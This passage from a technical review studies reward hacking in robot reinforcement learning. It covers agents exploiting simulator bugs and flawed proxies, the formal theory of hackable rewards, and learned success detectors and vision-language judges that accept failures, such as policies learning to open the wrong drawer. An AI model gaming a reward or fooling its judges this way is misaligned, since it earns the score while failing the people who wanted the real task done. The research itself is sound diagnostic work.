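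With the penalty, the final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the penalty, because the second robot also trained for 800 rollouts instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's. The reported results are also inconsistent in two places. The second robot's remaining cost of 1 means it ended with a unit of dirt it never delivered, although the text says it abandoned none. Both robots have a final sensor count of 23, although one gained 2 and the other gained 3 from the same start.

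Osei also proves a stronger guarantee for a version that nobody has trained yet. If the rules prevent the robot from exceeding a cost of $K$, then in every rollout it delivers at least the gain in the sensor count minus $K$. With $K = 1$, a robot that clears all four cells from the sensor's view must have delivered at least three units.

### Videos that score well while the task fails

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next, often as video. Given a starting image and an instruction, it can generate a clip of a robot carrying out the task. Engineers can use these predictions to train real robots or plan their actions. They can also train the world model itself by reinforcement learning, treating each generated clip as a rollout and scoring it with a reward model.

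Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained world models this way with two general-purpose video scorers, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex. The clips hardly improved, and the researchers found four recurring problems among those that scored well:

- Blur, shadows or obstructions hid physical errors.
- The robot barely moved, so there was little to get wrong.
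- The background became simpler, which made it easier to generate.
- The clip seemed to follow the instruction but broke physical laws.

One clip with concealed defects scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality, and a physically impossible one scored 3 out of 5 for physics. The scores mostly stayed within a narrow range during training, which suggests that the scorers couldn't distinguish success from failure, more than that the world model had become good at exploiting them.

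Li and colleagues replaced the scorers with a judge built around a VLM. The judge first describes the clip without seeing the instruction, so that it is less likely to mistake what the robot should do for what it did. It separately lists what the instruction requires, compares the two, and goes back over doubtful frames with the help of a motion tracker. It then grades task completion $T$, physical plausibility $P$ and visual quality $V$, which a fixed formula combines:

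$$(0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

On its own, this formula has the same weakness as the scorers. A clip in which the robot fails completely but everything looks perfect ($T = 0$, $P = V = 1$) gets 0.30, more than the 0.25 for a clip in which the robot does part of the task with major physical and visual defects ($T = 0.45$, $P = 0.25$, $V = 0.3$). Li and colleagues therefore added a "failure gate", which sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed or if the clip doesn't show whether an essential part happened.

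They tested the judge on 60 clips that deserved no reward and 20 that showed real progress, using two different VLMs.

| Scorer | Positive reward for the 60 bad clips | Zero reward for the 20 good clips |
|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 60 | 0 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 60 | 0 |
| Judge without failure gate (Doubao 2.1 Pro) | 48 | 3 |
| Full judge (Doubao 2.1 Pro) | 0 | 0 |
| Judge without failure gate (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | 51 | 1 |
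| Full judge (Qwen3.8-Flash-Next) | 3 | 1 |

These results probably make the judge look better than it is, because Li and colleagues used the same clips while developing it, and an automatic system rather than people labelled them. The comparison is also a harsh test of the two older scorers, because training compares clips made for the same instruction. A positive score for a failure therefore does little harm if successes score higher, and the table doesn't show whether they did. Training with the full judge raised three world models' accuracy on a benchmark of questions about robot tasks by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points, but those runs also used a new exploration method.

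### Faults in the world

Sometimes the test and the measurement are both correct, and the agent succeeds by doing something that should be impossible. Dharna and colleagues describe two teams of simulated agents that played hide-and-seek with movable walls, boxes and ramps. In an early version the playing field had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it. The seekers later learned to ride on boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the floor. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent them through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use them. The hiders who did this were in fact hidden, so improving the test for hiding wouldn't have helped.

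In a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle for them. Because the rewards were rising, the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the agents play.

Learned simulators also have faults that agents can exploit. One agent, trained entirely inside a world model of the shooting game Doom, found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing. It could also extinguish fireballs by moving in certain ways as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game, so the policy failed there.

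Training on hardware eliminates simulator faults but not the other two kinds of error. In a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary algorithm searched for a physical circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. It found one that worked as a radio and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The circuit scored well because the scoring function sampled its output for only two milliseconds at a time, and the signals were steady enough over that period.

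### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that covers errors in both the test and the measurement. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

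A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, and another counts only the attic.

| Policy | True return | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
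| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The attic-and-bedroom proxy also omits a room, but it only treats the first two policies as equal. It never reverses the owner's ranking, even if the table includes all eight combinations of rooms.

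But the proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also choose at random. If it cleans all three rooms 40% of the time and only the attic otherwise, its expected true return is $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$, and its expected return on the attic-and-bedroom proxy is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. The random policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true return is lower.

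Skalse and colleagues show that a true reward and a proxy are nearly always hackable, meaning that some policy is better than another under one reward and worse under the other. If the two rewards share no best policy, they are hackable because each reward's best policy scores higher under that reward than the other's best policy does. The same applies if they share no worst policy. Otherwise, take a policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both, and consider random mixtures of the two. For any policy $\pi$, one mixture matches its true return and one matches its proxy return. If these mixtures differ, any mixture between them is better than $\pi$ under one reward and worse under the other. The rewards avoid this only if the two mixtures coincide for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

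This argument covers policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. A harder proof extends the result to policies that depend only on the current state. Apart from a constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, the only unhackable proxy over all such policies is one that ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for a finite set of policies that differ in enough ways, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition that was missing from the original statement of this last theorem.

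A goal reward for tidying a table is therefore almost certainly hackable relative to everything the owner cares about. But the definition requires only that the two disagree somewhere, even if training would never lead there. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could solve climate change instead of washing dishes, though it would never learn to do so by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as clearly too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best policy under that proxy and a reference policy. This much weaker guarantee still rules out a trained policy that beats the reference on the proxy but does worse at the task.

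*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same idea to errors in a world model. A world model is exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another inside the model but a lower return in reality, as with the fireballs. The paper proves that any such case can be described as reward hacking, by constructing a proxy reward that reverses the real-world ranking of the two policies. The converse doesn't hold, because if a reward depends only on which buttons the agent presses, no error about the world can change the ranking of policies, but rewarding the wrong button can. Exploitation is also somewhat harder to rule out than reward hacking, since even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that an imperfect but useful model is safe from it. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding a relaxed form of exploitation.

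### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, but also tried longer training, finer control and better observations. On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell while the proxy reward held steady or rose, and on four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly.

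In one traffic task, an agent had to merge a car onto a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived. In most of the tasks studied, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand might have seen no problem.

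In the Atari game, however, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward, except for some agents, which found a bug that froze their plane in a safe place. None of the tasks involved a robot.

The two game agents described by Dharna and colleagues suggest that greater capability can make an agent either more or less likely to exploit its reward. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same NetHack task without discovering the yellow mold exploit. The researchers suspect that their agent found it because it explored better, thanks to an extra reward based on a language model's assessment of progress in the game. In Minecraft, greater competence seems to have prevented the exploit. An agent with additional training on the first few minutes of human play, when players make crafting tables and simple tools, didn't use the phantom-item exploit. An agent that can make a real crafting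 table can go on to earn rewards for better tools, which it can't do with a phantom table.

The effect of capability probably depends on which policy has the highest proxy return. In Minecraft, that policy did the real task, and weaker agents got stuck on the exploit. In the traffic simulation, the exploit had the highest return, so agents that were better at maximising the proxy were worse for drivers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mostly about language models, describes a similar change during training, in which the proxy tracks real quality early on but stops doing so as optimisation leads to outputs unlike those it was built to judge.

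### Are these just bugs?

There is a good case for treating these failures as ordinary bugs. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the documented examples as typically benign, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine flawed proxies did not lower the true reward. Several of the failures were also very simple to fix. The white lines fixed the illusion of grasping. An agent rewarded for seeing new images in Pokémon got stuck watching animated flowers and water, and it began to explore once its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new. Changing the boundary rules in StarCraft stopped agents from handing their battles to the built-in AI.

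These repairs worked because each failure had one identifiable cause. Simulator faults have been more persistent. After new walls stopped hide-and-seek agents from running away forever, the agents went on to exploit the physics of boxes and ramps. The StarCraft benchmark also had a second, unrelated exploit. Agents were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields, so they let the shields recover and then damaged them again. This reward repeated the mistake in the bicycle reward, because agents gained reward for damage but lost none when the shields recovered.

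Skalse and colleagues' theorem helps explain why such repairs can continue indefinitely. Fixing a bug corrects how the proxy ranks some policies, but unless the new proxy ranks all policies correctly, some errors remain. They matter only if training can find the misranked policies, and a better algorithm can find ones that earlier algorithms missed, as in NetHack. The published cases don't show how often this happens, because they include only exploits that researchers noticed and thought worth reporting.

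Exploits are hard to notice because a successful one looks like progress on the reward curve. Pan and colleagues tried to detect them automatically by comparing a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. They tested several detectors on five tasks. Some scored up to 89% on particular tasks, where guessing would score 50%, but every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

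## Can a learned model tell whether the goal has been reached?

A physical robot has no simulator state that shows whether the mug is in the rack, so engineers sometimes add instruments for a particular task, such as accelerometers that show whether a door is open or thermal cameras that track liquids (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*). But each new task needs new instruments, and a person can't label every state instead, because a training run can pass through tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A success detector that learns from images avoids both problems, but training then rewards the robot for whatever the detector accepts, even if the robot hasn't reached the goal.

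### Classifiers trained on pictures of the goal

The simplest detector is an image classifier. The designer photographs the kitchen with the mug in the rack and with the mug elsewhere, labels the photographs, and trains a neural network to output the probability $p(s)$ that an image $s$ shows success. A common reward is $\log p(s)$, which is 0 when $p(s)$ is 100%, −0.7 at 50% and −4.6 at 1%. The probability often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, so this reward also roughly measures progress.

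The classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of photographs. Suppose the gripper is above the rack in every photograph of success and somewhere else in every photograph of failure. The gripper's position then separates the sets as well as the mug's does, and training can go wrong as follows:

1. While moving at random, the arm passes over the rack without the mug. No photograph looked like this, and the classifier outputs 0.3.
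2. The reward is −1.2, much better than the usual −4.6, so training makes movements towards the rack more common.
3. The arm now tries many heights and angles near the rack. Some of them score 0.6 or 0.9, and training favours those.
4. The policy settles on a pose that scores 0.99 while the mug is still on the table.

The classifier is right about every photograph in its training set, but it can still mistake an unfamiliar failure for success. Singh and colleagues note that only a set of failures covering the whole state space would rule this out, and nobody can collect photographs of them all.

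### Adding the policy's own states

In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) keep retraining the classifier during reinforcement learning. The designer supplies only examples of success. In each round, the policy runs, the algorithm labels everything the policy did as a negative example, and the classifier learns to tell these negatives from the successes. If the policy finds a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that pose fills the next batch of negatives and its score falls.

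Real successes end up among the negatives too. To deal with this, the method, known as VICE, gives the classifier a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s,a)$ is a learned score that the policy trains on. The best classifier outputs 1/2 when an action in a given state is as common among the examples as in the policy's rollouts, and its output goes to 0 when the action occurs there only in the rollouts. Real successes therefore keep a much higher score than fake ones, provided the examples include similar successes.

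Fu and colleagues also let the designer say whether success should happen at every step, at one particular time, or at least once, which covers the three kinds of goal reward for the mug. For "at least once", the value of a rollout from some step onwards is

$$Q = \log\bigl(p + (1-p)\,e^{Q'}\bigr)$$

where $p$ is now the probability of success at that step and $Q'$ is the value of the rest of the rollout. This formula can turn doubt into near-certainty. If the classifier outputs 0.3 at each of ten steps, the formula gives a $1 - 0.7^{10} = 97\%$ chance of success. That would be right for ten separate chances, but a robot that stands still for ten steps produces the same doubtful image ten times.

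According to Singh and colleagues, VICE typically needed around 50,000 example images and millions of steps of experience. They reduced both, partly by reusing old experience and partly by asking a person questions. At fixed intervals, the robot takes the images collected since the last question and shows the person the one that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. The person answers yes or no. A training run used 25 to 75 questions, covering about 0.1% of the images or less. With this method, a physical robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object, each in one to four hours of practice.

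They had also tried asking about the images the classifier was least sure of, a standard approach when labels take a lot of work to collect, but this didn't work very well. The classifier needs to avoid falsely reporting success, even if it isn't accurate everywhere, and only images with high scores can be errors of that kind. The person still judges from an image, so a gripper that only appears to hold an object could fool both the classifier and the person.

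### Why false positives usually cost more

A false positive is a failure that the detector accepts, and a false negative is a success that it rejects. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability $q$, and the detector accepts a fraction $u$ of successes and a fraction $v$ of failures. The expected reward is

$$qu + (1-q)v = v + q(u - v)$$

If the detector makes its mistakes at random, a policy that succeeds more often still earns more reward on average, as long as $u$ is larger than $v$. Random errors of either kind mainly slow learning. A detector that reliably accepts one kind of failure is a serious problem, because the policy can learn to produce that failure every time.

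Suppose a robot has to put a can in a bin. When it tries, it succeeds in 40% of attempts and drops the can on the floor in the rest. It can also just lift the can and hold it, which succeeds in 90% of attempts. A detector that accepts every placed can and every lifted can gives placing an average reward of 0.4 and lifting 0.9, so training favours lifting. A second detector rejects every lifted can, but also 31% of the placed ones. The average reward is now 0.28 for placing and 0 for lifting, so training favours the real task despite the missed successes.

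Consistent false negatives do less harm. If the detector rejects mugs on the left side of the rack, the policy learns to put them on the right, which still completes the task. But false negatives can delay learning when success is rare. A robot that succeeds once in 200 attempts, with a detector that misses nine successes out of ten, has to wait about 2,000 attempts for its first reward. False negatives also do harm if the reward includes a large penalty for failure, since the robot is then penalized for doing the task correctly.

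### VLM judges and RoboReward

A classifier trained to recognize mugs in racks can't judge whether a towel is folded, but a vision-language model (VLM) takes the instruction as an input, so one model can judge many tasks. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as answering a question about a video. They trained the VLM Flamingo on videos from a simulated playroom, a real robot arm and people's everyday activities, with human labels marking whether and when each task succeeded. Because the model takes several frames, it can also judge how a task was done, such as whether an agent got wool without killing the sheep.

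Training such a judge requires examples of failure, but public robot datasets contain few because most of the recordings are demonstrations of how to do a task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures out of successes in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting it on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They note that this is hindsight replay in reverse. They also cut videos short, so that the robot stops partway through the task. A VLM then checked the new examples and discarded doubtful ones. Finally, they added RoboArena, a collection of real attempts, many of them failures, that people had scored.

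Each video has a score for its final state:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No relevant change |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but major requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | All requirements met |

Lee and colleagues trained two RoboReward models on about 45,000 examples and compared them with 20 other models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. No model was best across all the robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error on one set of recordings, at 0.40, but was off by 1.39 on another. The larger RoboReward model was also off by 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. An error of that size can easily cause a near miss to be scored as a success.

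Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, though its error on RoboArena hardly changed. Part of that rise is probably because many of the benchmark's failures come from the same procedure.

The more important test is whether a robot can learn from the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a physical arm on two tasks, rewarding it at the end of each attempt, and measured its success over 20 trials.

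| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's results were close to those from a person's rewards on the drawer task, differing by only two trials, but less close on the monkey task. The comparison isn't exact, because the person gave a reward of 1 or 0 while the models gave scores from 1 to 5.

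### Learning from comparisons

Scoring a failed attempt is harder than recognising that it is worse than a successful one. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a pen holder and then drops it, how much progress the robot has made isn't obvious. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) therefore train their reward model partly on comparisons between two rollouts, so they can use failed attempts that nobody has scored.

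Some training pairs contain a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction. Others contain videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The rest contain a successful video and a partly rewound version of it, in which the robot appears to undo its work. The training data contain over a million rollouts from people and 21 kinds of robot.

Robometer also learns to estimate progress at each frame. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. A separate output estimates whether the task is complete. Once trained, the model needs only one video and returns both estimates for every frame.

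Liang and colleagues tested what the comparisons add, using new recordings from three institutions. With progress labels alone, the final scores of successful and failed attempts differed by an average of only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding comparisons raised the gap to 0.24, and adding real failures raised it to 0.32.

They then used the model to train a physical arm to take a bowl out of a crowded dish rack and put it on the table. The reward model also determined when an attempt had succeeded and should end, so a person only had to reset the scene. Training took about 40 minutes.

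| Reward model | Success before training | Success after training | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 20% | 85% | 18 | 0 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 20% | 55% | 6 | 45 |

Of the 51 successes that RoboReward reported during training, 45 were false, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. The policy improved anyway. False positives did more damage in a second task, where the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the full reward, so the robot moved on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack and its success rate was still 20%, whereas training with Robometer raised it to 70%.

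The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues built it to score an attempt once, at the end, and here it scored attempts that were still in progress.

### A score at every step, a verdict at the end or a signal to stop

A score at every step guides the robot long before it succeeds, but, like the reward for holding a Lego brick, it can also reward the robot for stopping short of the goal. In the bowl experiment, Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward at every step before success, so a robot hovering near the goal with a progress score of 0.9 would still receive a reward of −0.1 per step.

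Frequent scoring also takes time. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured about a third of a second for each progress score or success verdict, and about seven seconds for a comparison of two frames that included a written explanation. They therefore requested a new reward only every ten steps and reused it in between.

Wu and colleagues also compared these outputs as rewards for the same simulated robot, whose starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. Training on progress scores raised this to 58.9%, on success verdicts to 57.0%, and on frame comparisons to 56.6%. Training on the sum of all three gave 55.3%, worse than any of them alone. Training on the simulator's own reward gave 60.7%, so there was little room for improvement. They trained only one policy with each reward, and the differences are about as large as the variation between repeated evaluations,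 so the ranking is tentative. In the same set-up, training on rewards from Robometer gave 57.4%, while the larger RoboReward model gave 53.4%, slightly below the starting policy.

A single verdict at the end of an attempt requires only one query and doesn't reward the robot for loitering. It doesn't solve the exploration problem, so it works best with a policy that already succeeds sometimes. A graded score may be easier to learn from than a yes-or-no verdict. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, policies trained on a VLM's progress score for the whole attempt did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while those trained on the VLM's yes-or-no verdicts did significantly worse.

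Using the model to decide when to stop is the most demanding of these uses, because every check is another chance for a false positive. If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting success at each of 240 steps, independently, it will end 91% of unsuccessful attempts too early. The robot then receives a reward for failing and loses the chance to practise the rest of the task. Missing a success is also a problem, because the robot carries on and may knock the bowl off the table.

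### Rewriting the instruction

VLMs tend to label a task complete too early when they haven't been adapted to it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a VLM often labeled a pick-and-place task complete when the robot had only picked up the object. A policy trained on these labels to fit a nut onto a peg collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

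Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction instead of the model. The designer provides three to ten demonstrations and marks when each one succeeds. The system cuts each demonstration off at every possible step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM receives examples of the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the system keeps if it improves the score

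$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

This repeats 100 times. For a task in which a robot moves a can, the judge accepted 26.1% of the unfinished clips and all of the finished ones with the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted none of the unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, and the score rose from 0.749 to 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.000, only slightly less, so Gumbsch and colleagues restart the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

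The new instructions describe what objects look like and specify which small misalignments to ignore. Some describe the scene incorrectly but still work. For example, one calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the VLM interprets the images.

Policies trained with the new instructions generally did better in simulation. On a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written success test. But the 0% false-positive rate was measured on the same clips the system used to choose the instruction, and the only failures in those clips are the early parts of good demonstrations. A policy in training fails in many other ways, and the clips don't test whether the judge would detect those failures.

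### A frozen VLM as a yes-or-no verifier

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the VLM's input images more carefully, without changing the VLM or the instruction. Its method, VLMeg, first adapts a video generator to the task with three to five expert videos. At the start of each attempt, the generator takes the current camera image and produces a video of the task going well from there. During the attempt, a small network compares each new camera image with the end of that video. If none is similar enough, the attempt earns no success reward and the VLM isn't used. Otherwise, the VLM receives the starting image, the last generated frame and the most similar image from the attempt, and answers whether the task is complete.

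The reference images make the question much easier. In a test where the robot had to close a tap, the VLM was right 100% of the time with them and 42% without them. It also mattered which image from the attempt the VLM was shown. The VLM recognised 100% of successes when the arm was close to its position in the expert videos, but only 20% when it was far from that position.

A separate reward for resembling the generated video helps the robot explore. On its own, this reward can favour copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object, and the VLM's verdict corrects for that. With policies trained from scratch, VLMeg outperformed RoboReward, Robometer and three other reward models on all 12 simulated tasks. RoboReward and Robometer had mostly been tested on improving policies that already partly worked, and they had no comparable exploration reward here. VLMeg also depends on a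 strong VLM, in this case GPT-5.5, and a smaller open model did much worse.

Judging the most similar image can count a failed attempt as a success, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. If the mug reaches the rack and then topples out, the chosen image will probably show it in the rack.

Judges are also becoming cheap enough to use on every attempt. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, of 95.2% on 268 new recordings of one model of robot. Computing costs were about 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts. Suppose both accuracies are 95.2%, and a robot early in training succeeds in 1% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the judge accepts nine or ten of the 10 successes and about 48 of the 990 failures, so about five out of six rewards go to failures. Once the robot succeeds half the time, about one reward in 20 goes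 to a failure. Both estimates assume that the judge is as accurate on the robot's new failures as on the recorded ones, but training favours the failures that the judge accepts.

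## Why can an accurate reward model still teach the wrong behaviour?

Engineers usually trust a reward model because it scores successful rollouts above failed ones in recorded tests and the robot succeeds more often after training on its scores. The second test would have exposed Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-fitting policy, which never succeeded. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the reward model passes both tests and the robot still learns to act on the wrong object more often.

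### Opening the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm faces a cabinet with three drawers and receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". A rollout succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed rollout counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the arm makes little progress on anything.

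The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and ended in a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with 5,040 rollouts per run. The reward at the end of each rollout was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight camera frames. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Other runs used either the larger RoboReward model or Robometer's published recipe. That recipe uses the step penalties and progress scores from the bowl experiment, which stop once the success estimate exceeds 0.6.

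| Reward | Runs | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Both numbers rose in all five Robometer runs. The control used the same task, starting policy and algorithm, so the reward must account for the extra 9.2 points of wrong-object failures (95% interval about 5 to 13). Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result.

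Another problem with the published recipe is that its success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes on drawer rollouts from a related experiment. It also accepted these failures about 60 steps earlier than the successes on average, so the robot avoided about 60 step penalties.

To find out where the new failures came from, Luo and colleagues used a second starting policy and compared its results in the same 512 test situations before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 189 of the wrong-object failures after training had previously been failures of another kind, and only 45 had been successes. Another 302 rollouts changed from other kinds of failure to success. Before training, the arm achieved little. Training mostly taught it to open a drawer, though often the wrong one.

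Whether the result was worse overall depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. *Correlated Proxies* counts training as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below that of the starting policy. If success is all that matters, the drawer training doesn't qualify, because success rose by 10.2 points. But wrong-object failures also rose by 10.9 points, so the true reward fell if opening the wrong drawer is more than about 94% as bad for the owner as a success is good.

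The policies also ran on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained conditions is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Robometer training raised success by 6.7 points, give or take 9.2. The physical trials are therefore stronger evidence that wrong-drawer openings increased than that both wrong-drawer openings and success increased.

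### How overall accuracy hides the error

AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 rollouts. It was 0.539, hardly better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, and 0.914 when they were compared with the remaining failures.

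The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others:

$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Luo and colleagues also rescored 3,584 recorded rollouts with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score of rollouts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01. With "open the top drawer", those same rollouts averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 average for rollouts that had opened the top drawer. Robometer's score therefore depends heavily on the kind of action in the instruction and very little on which drawer it names. RoboReward had the same weakness.

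This is a little surprising, because Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. But Liang and colleagues drew those pairs from different tasks across a very large dataset, where a model can often spot the mismatch without working out which of two similar objects the instruction means. Their ranking test probably didn't depend much on this distinction either, because it compared failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. On a scale from −1 (the reverse of the true order) to 1 (identical to it), Robometer's ranking scored 0.64, and those of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples of a robot performing the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

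### Which outcomes become more common

A short calculation explains why success and wrong-object failures rise together. It assumes that training includes a KL penalty, a charge for making rollouts more likely than they were under the initial policy. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces rollout $\tau$, let $\pi(\tau)$ be the same probability for the new policy, and let $r(\tau)$ be the rollout's score. Training then maximises

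$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(\tau) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one rollout to another can't increase this total. The quantity in brackets must therefore be the same for every rollout, which gives

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

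So the best policy produces the same rollouts as the initial policy, reweighted by the exponential of their scores. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$. Adding up the rollouts that have a given outcome $c$, such as "wrong drawer opened", gives that outcome's new share:

$$p(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p_0(c)$ is the outcome's initial share, $\bar r_c$ is its mean score and $\bar r$ is the mean score of all rollouts. Under such weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its mean score is above the overall mean, even if it scores no higher than success.

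In the drawer task, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all rollouts, so other failures averaged about 0.18. With $\beta = 2$, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Mean score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
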